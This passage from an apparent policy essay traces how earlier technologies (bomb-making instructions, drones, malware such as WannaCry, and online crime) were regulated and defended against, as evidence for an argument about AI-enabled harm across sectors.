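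The Senate adopted a ban on distributing bomb-making instructions in June 1995, but Congress removed it from the 1996 terrorism law and asked the Justice Department to study the question. The department reported in 1997 that such instructions were already easy to find in libraries and bookshops and online, but it thought a narrow ban could survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Congress passed one in 1999. It forbids sharing the information with the intention that someone use it in a violent federal crime, or giving it to someone known to be planning such a crime. The law also covers weapons of mass destruction, so on this point Congress wrote one rule for several kinds of harm.

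Publishing bomb-making instructions thus remained mostly legal in the United States, and the government put more effort into controlling explosives and protecting chemical plants and airports. The reasons were practical as well as constitutional. Instructions spread as easily as the files for printed guns, but each new bomb needs its own supply of material, and every purchase gives a seller another chance to refuse or call the police. The same reasoning applies to screening orders for synthetic DNA.

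Other democracies have restricted knowledge more. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the person planned an attack. Even so, Europol's 2022 report found that bomb-making instructions were circulating on encrypted messaging services, where authors can reach readers without going through a publisher or a shop.

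## Drones: one device and several authorities

Fences, guards and baggage scanners work at ground level, so a small drone can fly over them. The most common kind is the quadcopter, a battery-powered aircraft with four rotors that a pilot steers by radio while watching video from its camera. Photographers, surveyors and farmers buy quadcopters in large numbers. With little or no modification, a quadcopter can also drop a grenade, bring a phone to a prisoner or make an airport stop flights.

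### From Mosul to the airports

Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held parts of Iraq and Syria, first killed with a drone in October 2016, when a bomb hidden in one exploded as two Kurdish soldiers examined it. The group also fitted shop-bought quadcopters with a cheap mechanism for dropping small bombs. Rassler's *The Islamic State and Drones* (2018) puts the peak in spring 2017, at between 60 and more than 100 bombings a month. General Raymond Thomas, who led American special operations forces, said the Iraqi offensive nearly halted early that year when 70 drones flew within 24 hours and the only response was small-arms fire. The drones did not kill large numbers of people, and reported sightings fell to seven in September 2017 as the group declined. No single seller could have stopped the group, because it had bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven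 countries.

In December 2018, reported drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport on and off for three days, disrupting about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Nobody ever found a drone (DroneDJ, *Drones, paranoia, and panic*, 2025). Officials closed the airport because they could not rule out a collision, so a false report can disrupt flights as easily as a true one.

The same difficulty recurred on a larger scale in autumn 2025. Danish police said that a skilled pilot flew two or three large drones over Copenhagen Airport on September 22. The airport closed for nearly four hours, and Carey (2025) reported in *Denmark facing 'high threat of sabotage' after drones shut Copenhagen Airport* that more than 100 flights were cancelled and 20,000 passengers were affected. Oslo's airport closed the same evening, Munich's on October 2, and those in Brussels and Liège in November. Paternoster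 and Schumann (2025) found in *Fact-checking Europe's 'drone problem'* that drone disruptions at European airports quadrupled between January 2024 and November 2025.

Their figure counts disruptions, many of which may have involved no drone. The Dutch newspaper Trouw reviewed about 60 sightings in 11 countries, and The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* summarises the results. Four cases involved confirmed Russian drones, all in Poland, Romania or Moldova. In 40 cases, there was no visual, radar or debris evidence of a drone. Trouw's map also showed three hobby or tourist drones and 11 objects that were not drones. Norwegian police closed the Oslo investigation for lack of evidence, according to Devdiscourse's *European Airports on High Alert Over Phantom Drone Sightings* (2025).

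In Ukraine, UN human rights monitors attributed more than a quarter of civilian deaths in January 2025 to short-range drones. That June, Ukraine launched small drones from hiding places inside Russia and hit strategic bombers far from the front. *Playbook or Rental?*, by the think tank CSIS, concludes that distance from a war no longer protects a target. The Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy argues that the war's innovations are also making it easier for non-state groups to attack from farther away, faster and with more drones.

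Several incidents in 2026 took place well away from any front line. On May 17 a drone hit an electrical generator at the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. One reactor unit relied on emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours, according to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026). Nobody was hurt and radiation levels stayed normal. In June American prosecutors charged five men with plotting to fly explosive-laden drones over a martial arts event at the White House. In August drones grounded firefighting aircraft during wildfires in Washington state, as Police1's *'If you see a drone, call 911'* (2026) reported. Airport closures also continued, with Luxembourg's only airport shutting twice in four days in September. On October 23 drone threats severely restricted all four of Moscow's main airports, according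 to AIRLIVE's *Drone threats forced Emirates A380 flight EK133 to Moscow DME to hold* (2026).

Drones are a steadier problem at prisons and borders. Prisons in England and Wales recorded 1,712 drone incidents in the year to March 2025, 43% more than the year before. Criminal networks use drones to bring prisoners drugs, weapons and phones, and smugglers use drones to watch border patrols. American sensors detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the Mexican border in the second half of 2024.

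### What each defence can stop

| Defence | How it works | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The owner gives a name to the aviation authority and marks the drone with a number | Owners who don't register; a drone that nobody recovers |
| Remote identification | The drone broadcasts its identity, its position and usually the pilot's position | Home-made and altered drones |
| Built-in no-fly zone | The maker's software keeps the drone out of mapped areas | Altered software; drones from makers that don't include the feature |
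| Detection | Radar, radio sensors and cameras look for drones | Small, low or radio-silent drones; birds and aircraft also cause false alarms |
| Jamming | Radio noise cuts the drone off from its pilot or from navigation satellites | Drones that need neither link |
| Takeover | A device takes over the drone's control link and lands it | Drones with an unfamiliar link, or none |
| Interception | A net, projectile or second drone stops it in the air | Several drones at once |

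Registration, remote identification and no-fly zones depend on a cooperative pilot or an unaltered drone. They suit careless hobbyists, who account for most peacetime incursions. The US has required registration since December 2015, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has enforced remote identification since March 2024. Neither would have hindered Islamic State. During the battle for Mosul, the coalition tried to cover the whole city with a no-fly zone for commercial drones, and the group reportedly evaded it by changing the drones' software or shielding their satellite receivers, though Rassler is unsure how well these methods worked. In January 2025, DJI, the leading manufacturer, replaced its American no-fly zones with warnings that a pilot can dismiss.

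Jamming works against most commercial drones, but it also affects other people's radios, and the jammed drone still has to land or crash somewhere. Both sides in Ukraine now use drones that trail a thin optical fibre to carry the pilot's commands, so there is no radio link to jam and no control signal for a radio sensor to detect.

Shooting down a drone is often riskier than waiting. Danish officials decided against it at Copenhagen because of the passengers, the aircraft on the runways and the nearby fuel depots, according to AP News' *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours* (2025). Over a full stadium, falling debris could hurt the crowd. American planners for the 2026 football World Cup therefore chose an interceptor that catches a drone in a tethered net and tows it away, as well as devices that take control of a drone and land it at a set spot.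 They estimated that officers would have about 90 seconds to decide how to respond after detecting a drone.

### Why American police could not act

Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so an officer who shot one down risked breaking laws written to protect airliners. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and the Evolving Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS) Landscape* (2026) adds that intercepting a drone's signals to find the pilot might count as wiretapping, jamming them might break communications law, and taking over the controls might count as hacking.

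The Preventing Emerging Threats Act of 2018 exempted the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security from these laws, but only for protecting certain facilities and assets from a credible threat. The Defense and Energy Departments had separate powers. State and local police had no such powers and had to work through the FBI. CSIS counts 121,000 requests for help from stadiums and other venues since 2018, of which federal agencies met 77. Most events pass without a dangerous drone, so the figure is better evidence of how scarce the help was than of how much harm followed. But demand was growing. American football stadiums recorded about a dozen incursions in the 2017 season and 2,845 in 2023.

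Congress widened these powers through the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defence act for 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. Federal agencies may now act whenever they need to enforce the law or protect the public. Trained state, local, tribal and territorial officers, including prison staff, may also bring drones down. A rule that took effect on July 1, 2026 set the detailed terms, and the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes them.

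- **Training:** Officers who will bring drones down take a two-week FBI course in Alabama, with a shorter version for prison staff. An online course is enough for detection alone.
- **Equipment:** Agencies may use only the makes and models on a federal list.
- **Before an operation:** A designated official signs a plan, and the agency notifies the federal government. Prisons and other permanent sites can get a plan approved for up to a year.
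- **During it:** Officers must judge that the threat is credible and respond in proportion. They must tell the FAA within five minutes of activating equipment that can stop a drone.
- **Afterwards:** The agency reports any action against a drone within 48 hours.

The World Cup began three weeks before the rule took effect, so the federal government swore in 60 state and local officers as temporary federal officers, who could act only under federal supervision. By July 15 the FBI had detected nearly 1,600 illegal drones around the American venues, and officers seized more than 700 during the tournament, according to Police1. Few of the pilots appear to have meant any harm. In Kansas City, where officers had seized 16 drones by mid-June, Axios' *How law enforcement is stopping drones at the World Cup* (2026) reported at least five federal citations and one arrest, of a person with outstanding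 warrants. The tournament therefore tested the system thoroughly against hobbyists, but it provided little evidence of how well the system would stop a determined attacker.

On August 21 the New York police announced that they would use their own authority to stop unauthorised drones over the US Open tennis tournament. The department claimed to be the first state or local agency to do so (Kost 2026, *NYPD says it will shoot down unauthorized drones over US Open*).

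### Eight years to reach the local police

Federal agencies got counter-drone powers about two years after Islamic State's first deadly drone attack. Local police waited much longer. In April 2018, the Heritage Foundation (2018), a conservative think tank, called for them to have these powers, arguing that they would bear most of the burden of protecting the public. The law came seven years and eight months later, and the New York operation followed eight months after that, a total lag of at least eight years and four months. The lag may prove longer, because an announcement is weak evidence that a defence works.

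The main obstacle behind this delay was in Congress. Technology explains little of it, since jammers and nets existed well before 2025. Daskal (2025) told the Senate in May that Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Ron Johnson, a Republican, had repeatedly offered legislation to widen the powers, and that Congress had failed to act.

The new powers also created a backlog for training. By July 1, 2026, the FBI's school had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, in a country with about 18,000 police agencies, giving priority to the World Cup's host cities. The Homeland Security secretary said that more people wanted to attend than the school could hold. CSIS expects football stadiums, the 2028 Olympics, border forces and operators of critical infrastructure to add to the demand. This is better evidence for the strain assumption than the staff cuts at CISA, because the shortage comes from several sectors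 needing the same few specialists at once. But it also shows that a fairly narrow technology can cause such strain, so the problem did not begin with general-purpose AI.

### One route or several

Drones fit the first premise of the argument if "the route to the victim" means a flight through low airspace, past any ground defenses. Because drones share this route, defenders can reuse equipment against them. A radio sensor that finds a drone over a stadium can find one over a prison, and Los Angeles can use its World Cup equipment again at the Olympics. Little of this equipment helps against anything except drones.

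Counted more finely, drones do harm by several routes. A dropped grenade harms by blast, a collision by impact, a prison delivery through the drugs inside it and a spying flight through the pictures it takes. Blast causes most of the deaths, nearly all of them in wars. In peacetime, smuggling and disrupted flights are far more common than bombings, so there are too many exceptions to say that drones do harm "mainly" by one route. The coarse count also creates a problem for the argument about AI. If everything that arrives by air follows one route, then so does everything that arrives over a computer network, and hacking, online fraud and political persuasion would merge into a single domain, with only biological harm clearly separate.

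The second premise, that one sector could build the defence, is false on either count. The FAA controls the airspace and registers drones, but it does not police stadiums or run prisons. During the World Cup, the FBI commanded the defence in three cities and parts of Homeland Security commanded it in the other eight. Homeland Security had warned in May that equipment from different agencies could interfere and leave gaps. Jamming also involved the telecommunications regulator, the FCC, and then the mobile phone industry. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) records that the industry's trade association asked the FCC to reconsider four of its counter-drone decisions.

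Europe has similar disputes over who is responsible. Theo Francken, Belgium's defence minister, said in November 2025 that people had at first regarded drones over military bases as the armed forces' own problem, before drones began to threaten civilian sites. DW reported that Michael O'Leary, the head of the airline Ryanair, argued that governments should pay for airports' defences because drones are a matter of national security. A soldier defending a base can often shoot at a drone, while an airport manager faced with the same model can only wait for it to leave.

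## Malware before AI: many victims and one community of defenders

Every airport that wants protection from drones needs its own equipment and someone with the authority to use it. Computer owners have an advantage because many of them run the same software. When the software's maker learns of a flaw, it can write one repair, called a patch, and send it to all its customers. Defenders took about thirty years to build the institutions that make this work, and they often acted only after an attack.

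### From a student's worm to a national agency

On November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers, mainly for researchers. The worm entered them through flaws in two common programs, guessed weak passwords, and used settings that let trusted computers connect without a password. It destroyed no files, but its copies slowed many machines until they were unusable. Newspapers reported 6,000 infections. According to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), that figure came from applying the infection rate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about 10%, to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users estimated between 1,000 and 3,000.

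University programmers wrote repairs within two days but had trouble distributing them because nobody knew whom to call, and many sites had disconnected from the network, which also cut them off from advice. One warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security*. On November 14 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. It had a staff of five, more than 100 specialists on call and no power to give orders. Other organisations set up their own teams, and in 1990 they formed an international forum that grew to 313 teams in 68 countries. William Scherlis, one of the DARPA scientists who proposed the first team, thought having many teams was good because nobody would have trusted a single one enough.

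A second problem appeared within weeks. GAO described it as a race, because publishing a repair also shows intruders where the flaw is. The University of California, Berkeley published a patch for a file-transfer program in October 1988, and intruders used the flaw to enter several sites in November and December. Mitre, a research organisation, had patched many of its computers but not the one the intruders found. Another victim was still waiting for a supplier's patch.

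By the late 1990s, security companies kept separate lists of software flaws and often used different names for the same flaw, so a customer with two scanning tools could not easily tell whether two warnings concerned the same problem. Two Mitre researchers proposed a common list in January 1999. The list, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), opened that September with 321 entries, each with its own number. According to the CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024), more than 400 organisations in 40 countries now contribute. They added 28,961 entries in 2023, well before AI tools caused a much larger surge. The list depends on American government money, and in April 2025 its contract came within a day of lapsing.

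Microsoft used to release each patch when it was ready. Companies usually test a patch before installing it, in case it breaks something else, so irregular releases made it hard to plan the work. In October 2003 Microsoft switched to a monthly schedule but kept the option of releasing urgent patches at any time. Bekker's *Microsoft Puts Out First Monthly Security Bulletin* (2003) reported that the first batch fixed seven flaws, five of them critical. Microsoft's *Reflecting on 20 years of Patch Tuesday* (2023) credits the schedule with encouraging other firms, including the chipmakers AMD and Intel, to coordinate their updates.

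Information-sharing centres, by contrast, are organised by industry. In 1998 the Clinton administration encouraged the industries that run essential services to set them up, and the banks opened theirs in 1999. A bank that notices a new kind of attack tells the centre, which warns the other members, often without naming the bank.

Congress created CISA, the national cybersecurity agency, in November 2018 from an existing part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA issues warnings, helps victims and sponsors the CVE list. Since 2021 it has also published a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. Federal civilian agencies must fix these flaws by a deadline, but a private hospital doesn't have to.

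### WannaCry

On March 14, 2017, Microsoft patched a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017) warned that an attacker could run programs on another machine by sending it specially written messages. The US National Security Agency had a tool that exploited the flaw, but somebody stole it, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April.

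WannaCry struck on May 12, 59 days after the patch. It was a worm that spread using the stolen tool, and it was also ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, counts more than 200,000 affected computers in at least 100 countries. *WannaCry (2017)*, from the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, gives a figure of more than 300,000 in 150 countries. The United States, Britain and several allies blamed North Korea. On the evening of the attack, a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address he had found in the worm's code. The worm tried to contact this address before locking files and stopped if it got a reply, so registering the address worked as an off switch.

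WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for England's National Health Service (NHS). It locked 34 out of computers or equipment, and the other 46 had switched off systems as a precaution or lost access to records shared with an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere, and the NHS cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments, based on 6,912 known cancellations. Health organisations reported no harm to patients, but nobody recorded how many ambulances were diverted.

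The usual estimate of WannaCry's cost to the NHS is £92 million, from the Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018). It consists of £19 million in lost care and £73 million in IT support, nearly all of it after the attack. Both figures are rough because the department had not collected costs at the time. It assumed that the attack had disrupted 1% of a week's care, and estimated the repair work from each organisation's size and level of disruption. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used hospital records instead, and found about 6% fewer admissions at infected hospitals that week but no significant change in activity across all trusts.

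Most of the infected NHS computers ran Windows 7, so the March patch would have protected them. On March 17 and again on April 28, NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had told trusts to install it. But it could not compel them to, and the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. NHS Digital had already inspected security at 88 trusts, and none had passed. A minority of the affected machines ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer routinely patched. Some were MRI scanners that only the manufacturer could update, although trusts could have isolated them from the network.

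### One route into many sectors

WannaCry stopped production at some Renault factories and hit FedEx, the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica and schools in China, according to the BBC's *Cyber-attack*. The University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Global Weekly Executive Summary, May 24, 2017* (2017) adds railways in Germany and Russia and a Russian bank. The victims belonged to different sectors and suffered different losses, but WannaCry reached them all through the same flaw in Windows.

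The same patch could therefore protect a car factory and a hospital, and Hutchins could help both without knowing anything about cars or medicine. Malware raised mainly one kind of harm, as the first premise requires, even though its victims were varied. It also shows that harm can rise in many sectors on the same day without overwhelming them, provided that one repair works for all. AI-assisted crime in banks, hospitals and elections can therefore support the third premise only if the crimes reach people by different routes.

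WannaCry also shows why hacking and online fraud should count as separate routes, although both arrive over a network. The worm exploited a software flaw, while fraud relies on deceiving a person, so patching a computer does not stop its owner from sending money to a fraudster. The two routes overlap somewhat, since many intrusions begin with a deceptive email.

Even against worms, a patch was not always enough. NotPetya, which spread in June 2017, used the same Windows flaw but also collected passwords from the computers it entered, so a single unpatched machine could give it access to patched ones on the same network. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers.

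### What hospitals and pipelines had to do for themselves

Many later ransomware gangs chose their victims and broke in by hand. They might spend days exploring a network and copying sensitive files before locking anything. If a gang logs in with a stolen password, there may be no flaw for the software's maker to fix.

In 2021, a gang called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The gang entered through an old remote-access account that required only a password. On May 7, the company found the ransom demand and shut down the pipeline. The malware had affected its business computers, and the company feared that the attack would reach the equipment that controls the flow of fuel. It paid about $4.4 million and began restarting the pipeline after five days. By then, panic buying had emptied many filling stations.

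A week after the Colonial attack, another gang forced Ireland's health service to switch off its computer systems nationwide. The gang soon handed over, without payment, a key to unlock the files, but full recovery took about four months.

Both organisations needed backups that the attackers could not reach, but their other needs differed. A pipeline company can separate its office computers from its pipeline controls, so that fuel keeps moving when the billing system fails. Doctors need patients' records and test results during treatment, so hospitals have to practise working on paper and agree where to send emergency patients. An attack can also affect hospitals whose own computers are safe. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* links an attack on one hospital group to disruption at neighbouring hospitals, and notes a marked rise in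 attacks on healthcare over a decade.

Each sector's authorities set its rules. American pipeline companies had followed voluntary security guidelines until the Transportation Security Administration, which also handles airport screening, issued its first binding order three weeks after the Colonial attack. The order required them to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours and appoint a cybersecurity coordinator. More detailed requirements followed in July.

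The English health service began its own security programme after WannaCry. It spent £61 million on local computer security in 2017–18 and planned to spend more than £250 million in total by 2021. It also hired IBM to help run a centre that monitors for attacks. Inspectors began to consider data security when judging how well a trust was led. Regulations in May 2018 gave the health department more power over trusts that neglected data security.

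Even so, progress was slow. The government told trusts in 2014 to plan their move away from Windows XP, but about 2,300 NHS computers still used it in 2019, according to *Ransomware*, a review of attacks on Windows networks. More than a million computers worldwide still had the old file-sharing system switched on and visible from the internet, though some may have had the patch.

Lessons did not pass easily between sectors either. In February 2024 intruders disrupted Change Healthcare, which processes payments for American hospitals and pharmacies. They used a remote-access account that needed only a password, as other intruders had at Colonial three years earlier. A second login check, such as a code on a phone, was a cheap and well-known remedy. So the second premise, that one sector could build the defence, is only half right for malware. Software companies could repair shared flaws, but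 each organisation still had to control who logged in and prepare to work without its computers.

### Tools that find flaws automatically

Software makers could find some flaws with automated tools. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or damaged inputs and records which ones make it crash. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown in an equation and works out which values would lead the program down each possible path. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that such tools have outperformed people at finding flaws for years, in that they work on a scale no person could match. Attackers and defenders could both download them freely, but defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that society absorbed these tools without extraordinary government intervention and ask why language models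 should need more.

The history mostly supports Kapoor and Narayanan. In 1995 two programmers released SATAN, a free tool that scanned networks for weaknesses, despite widespread fears that it would help criminals. No lasting wave of break-ins followed. Since 2016 Google has run fuzzers on important open-source programs through its OSS-Fuzz service, which had helped to fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by August 2023. In 2013 a group of 41 countries agreed to control exports of certain hacking software, but security researchers objected that the wording would hinder their work, and the group narrowed it in 2017. Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that the United States restricted encryption, a technology that later became essential to online banking. A ban on fuzzers might likewise have deprived defenders of a useful tool.

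The word "absorbed" fits software companies better than their users. A fuzzer can help Microsoft find a flaw, but a hospital remains exposed until it installs the patch. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this gap, naming schools, hospitals and power grids among the poorly defended. They also accept that earlier transitions were painful and that government action to improve security might have reduced the harm. The growth of ransomware while these tools were spreading is weak evidence against free access, because stolen passwords and old, unpatched flaws explain much of that growth.

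The comparison with AI is weaker because fuzzers did only part of an attacker's work. A fuzzer typically produces a crash, and a skilled person then has to work out whether the crash allows a break-in and, if so, write the code to exploit it. A defender can often fix the bug without doing either. Free access favoured defenders partly because the tools were limited in this way, and a tool that could also write the attack would remove some of that advantage.

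Defenders also had decades to develop their tools. Fuzzing began as a student project at the University of Wisconsin in the autumn of 1988, the same season the Morris worm spread. AFL, the free fuzzer that made the method popular, appeared in 2013, and OSS-Fuzz followed in 2016.

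## The internet and the banking system: earlier technologies that served many kinds of crime

The internet has carried the Morris worm and WannaCry, as well as scam emails, photographs of child abuse, terrorist propaganda and orders for drugs. Banks moved the profits of smugglers, thieves and fraudsters long before home computers existed. AI may therefore not be the first technology to contribute to the growth of several kinds of harm, and governments have already tried to fight many crimes through one group of companies.

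### Old crimes on a new network

*Cyber / online crime*, by Britain's Crown Prosecution Service, divides online crime into two groups. Cyber-dependent crimes need an online device as both tool and target, as when a hacker breaks into a company's server. Cyber-enabled crimes are traditional crimes that computers let people commit on a larger scale. Swindlers were already mailing letters in the name of invented prisoners in the nineteenth century, but each letter took time and needed a stamp.

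The second group accounts for most of the money that victims lose. The FBI's complaint centre recorded losses of $20.877 billion in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. Cyber-enabled fraud made up $17.7 billion, or 85%, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The FBI says the centre received about 2,000 complaints a month when it opened in 2000. It received 288,000 in 2015 and more than a million in 2025, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*. Some of that growth may reflect better awareness of where to complain.

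Reports of child abuse material grew even faster. American platforms must report any they find to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The New York Times counted just over 3,000 reports of abuse images in 1998. In 2025 the tipline received 21.3 million reports of child sexual exploitation, and platforms attached 61.8 million images, videos and other files to their reports, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC's *Data Insights* stresses that these are counts of reports, which do not measure how common the crime is. For example, the total fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024 partly because platforms began to bundle reports about the same viral material, according to the campaign group Fight the New Drug.

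Drug dealers moved online later. Silk Road, the first large drug market on the dark web (sites reachable only with special software that hides users' locations), opened in 2011 and had about 14,000 listings when the FBI closed it in 2013. Its successor, AlphaBay, had more than 250,000 listings for drugs and toxic chemicals when police closed it in 2017, according to the US Justice Department, and another 100,000 for goods such as stolen identity documents, hacking tools and guns. Even so, the UN drugs office put sales on the main dark-web drug markets at about $315 million a year in 2021, roughly 1% of what people in the EU alone spend on illegal drugs.

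Terrorists' presence online is easier to document than its effect on recruitment. The communication scholar Gabriel Weimann counted about a dozen terrorist websites in 1998 and more than 4,300 by 2005. Researchers at the University of Maryland found that social media played some part in the radicalisation of nearly 90% of the American extremists in their data for 2016. But most young Americans used social media by then, so many of these people might have found the same ideas another way.

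These harms reach people by different routes. A fraud victim sends a payment, a drug user swallows a pill, and a terrorist's victim may never have been online. If harms are classified as finely as they are for guns and malware, the internet contributed to several kinds, and AI is not the first technology to do so.

However, these harms grew over about twenty years, and several separate inventions drove them. Fraud and abuse images spread with the web in the 1990s. Large online drug markets also needed software for anonymous browsing and Bitcoin, which appeared only in 2009. Islamic State's online recruitment in the 2010s relied on social networks and smartphones.

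### From separate units to one regulator

At first, governments and companies responded to each crime separately. The table gives the year each body or set of rules began to operate.

| Year | Body or law | Where | Main harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Internet Watch Foundation, an industry hotline | Britain | Child abuse images |
| 1998 | CyberTipline | United States | Child sexual exploitation |
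| 2000 | FBI complaint centre | United States | Fraud at first, later most online crime |
| 2001 | National Hi-Tech Crime Unit | Britain | Hacking and other serious computer crime |
| 2004 | Budapest Convention | International | Hacking, computer fraud, child abuse images, copyright |
| 2010 | Counter Terrorism Internet Referral Unit | Britain | Terrorist material |
| 2017 | Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, founded by four technology companies | International | Terrorist material |
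| 2023–24 | Digital Services Act | EU | Illegal content and goods of every kind, and wider risks to society |
| 2025 | Online Safety Act | Britain | More than 130 priority offences, and material harmful to children |

Some of the narrow bodies did their own jobs well. The Internet Watch Foundation began after London police warned internet providers that they could face prosecution over abuse images on their discussion boards. The companies agreed to remove whatever the foundation's hotline identified. Britain hosted 18% of the abuse material known to the foundation in 1996 and less than 1% from 2003 onwards. Much of it moved to servers abroad, where British users could still reach it.

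Police work was less consistent. By 2010 the Home Office covered online fraud, threats to children, hate crime and terrorism in one strategy, but victims still had to deal with different bodies. HMICFRS's *Cyber*, an inspection of how police in England and Wales handled cyber-dependent crime, found too much variation between forces. Victims often got confusing or misleading advice about whether anyone would investigate. A parliamentary committee noted in 2022 that fraud made up 40% of crime but received 2% of police funding.

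The Council of Europe opened the Budapest Convention for signature in November 2001, and it came into force in July 2004. About 80 countries have joined, but Russia, home to many ransomware gangs, has not. Members must criminalize hacking, computer fraud and child abuse images, which lets their police cooperate on cases that cross borders. They must also give police powers to preserve and obtain computer data. These powers apply to any crime that leaves electronic evidence, so a detective can use them to investigate a murder or a drug deal as well as a virus. The convention therefore gave separate police units the same powers without merging the units.

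The two newer laws put duties on the platforms, whereas since 1996 American law has protected platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

| | EU: Digital Services Act | Britain: Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| Became law | October 2022 | October 2023 |
| Duties began | August 2023 for the largest platforms, February 2024 for others | March 2025 for illegal content, July 2025 for protecting children |
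| Regulator | European Commission for the largest platforms, national authorities for others | Ofcom |
| Highest fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater |
| Fines so far | 3, totalling €870 million, by July 2026 | 31, totalling over £7 million, by October 2026 |

Both laws require a platform to work out how its service could spread illegal material and then take reasonable steps to reduce that risk. The European law mostly relies on other laws to define what is illegal, so rules on toys still determine which toys are unsafe, and criminal law still determines what counts as fraud. The platform's duty to look for risks is the same in each case.

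Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has to deal with several kinds of harm at once. Its October 2026 update covered both X's first quarterly report on hate and terror content and Ofcom's investigation of Grok, the chatbot available on X (Ofcom, 2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, people had used Grok to undress real people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, estimates that this produced at least 23,000 child abuse images. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI law or better enforcement of existing law, because the Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks should have helped to prevent the scandal.

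### What the platform laws have done so far

The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act more than two years after the law's first duties took effect. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. X's paid blue ticks misled users about who had been verified and exposed them to impersonation scams (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X asked an EU court to annul the decision, and the US government backed the challenge in September 2026 (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

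The Commission's next two fines were against online marketplaces, €200 million for Temu in May 2026 and €550 million for AliExpress in July (Jahangir, 2026). Both had failed to properly assess the risk that sellers would offer illegal goods, which in AliExpress's case included unsafe toys and dangerous cosmetics. The Commission regards poor risk assessment as a particularly serious breach, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). By October the Commission had accepted Temu's plan to fix the problem, and Temu had four months to produce an interim assessment.

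Meta avoided an EU fine in November 2026 by promising to make illegal posts easier to report. Reporting one had sometimes taken as many as 20 clicks, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026).

Three days later, Meta faced a more serious complaint in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission found that scammers had placed millions of deceptive adverts on Facebook and Instagram, which EU users had seen billions of times. Some showed AI-made images of public figures who seemed to have grown rich from an investment. It also found that the danger had hardly changed over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. This suggests that requiring a company to assess a risk can produce paperwork without reducing the risk, although the finding is provisional and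 Meta can contest it. Among other remedies, the Commission suggested that Meta warn banks about suspicious adverts.

Britain has imposed more fines but collected little of the money. Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee in a letter that only two of the 11 providers Ofcom had fined had paid. Their payments came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Most of Ofcom's early targets were small sites abroad with no British assets to seize, and some had registered in places that reveal little about a company's owners. A court can order firms to cut off a site's payments or block access to it, but not solely because the site hasn't paid a fine. Griffiths asked for nonpayment to be made sufficient grounds, and for orders to be allowed against sites that have withdrawn from Britain but could easily return.

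Some fines have gone unpaid, but some services have changed their practices. A pornography site introduced age checks as Ofcom fined it £730,000 (Ofcom, 2026). File-sharing services adopted software that detects child abuse images, according to SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* (2025). Such changes are better evidence of success than fines, but nobody has yet shown that fewer people in Britain or the EU suffer fraud or abuse because of the laws. GRC Report's *Ofcom Sets Out Enforcement Approach as UK Online Safety Regime Takes Hold* says that Ofcom had investigated more than 100 services in 18 months. The Act covers more than 100,000 companies, however, so most have had little direct contact with the regulator.

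Britain took about 29 years to get from the police warnings about child abuse images in 1996 to a general legal duty on platforms. The industry hotline reduced the harm during that time. Ofcom was already strengthening the rules 20 months after the first duties began (*Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

### Why criminals need banks

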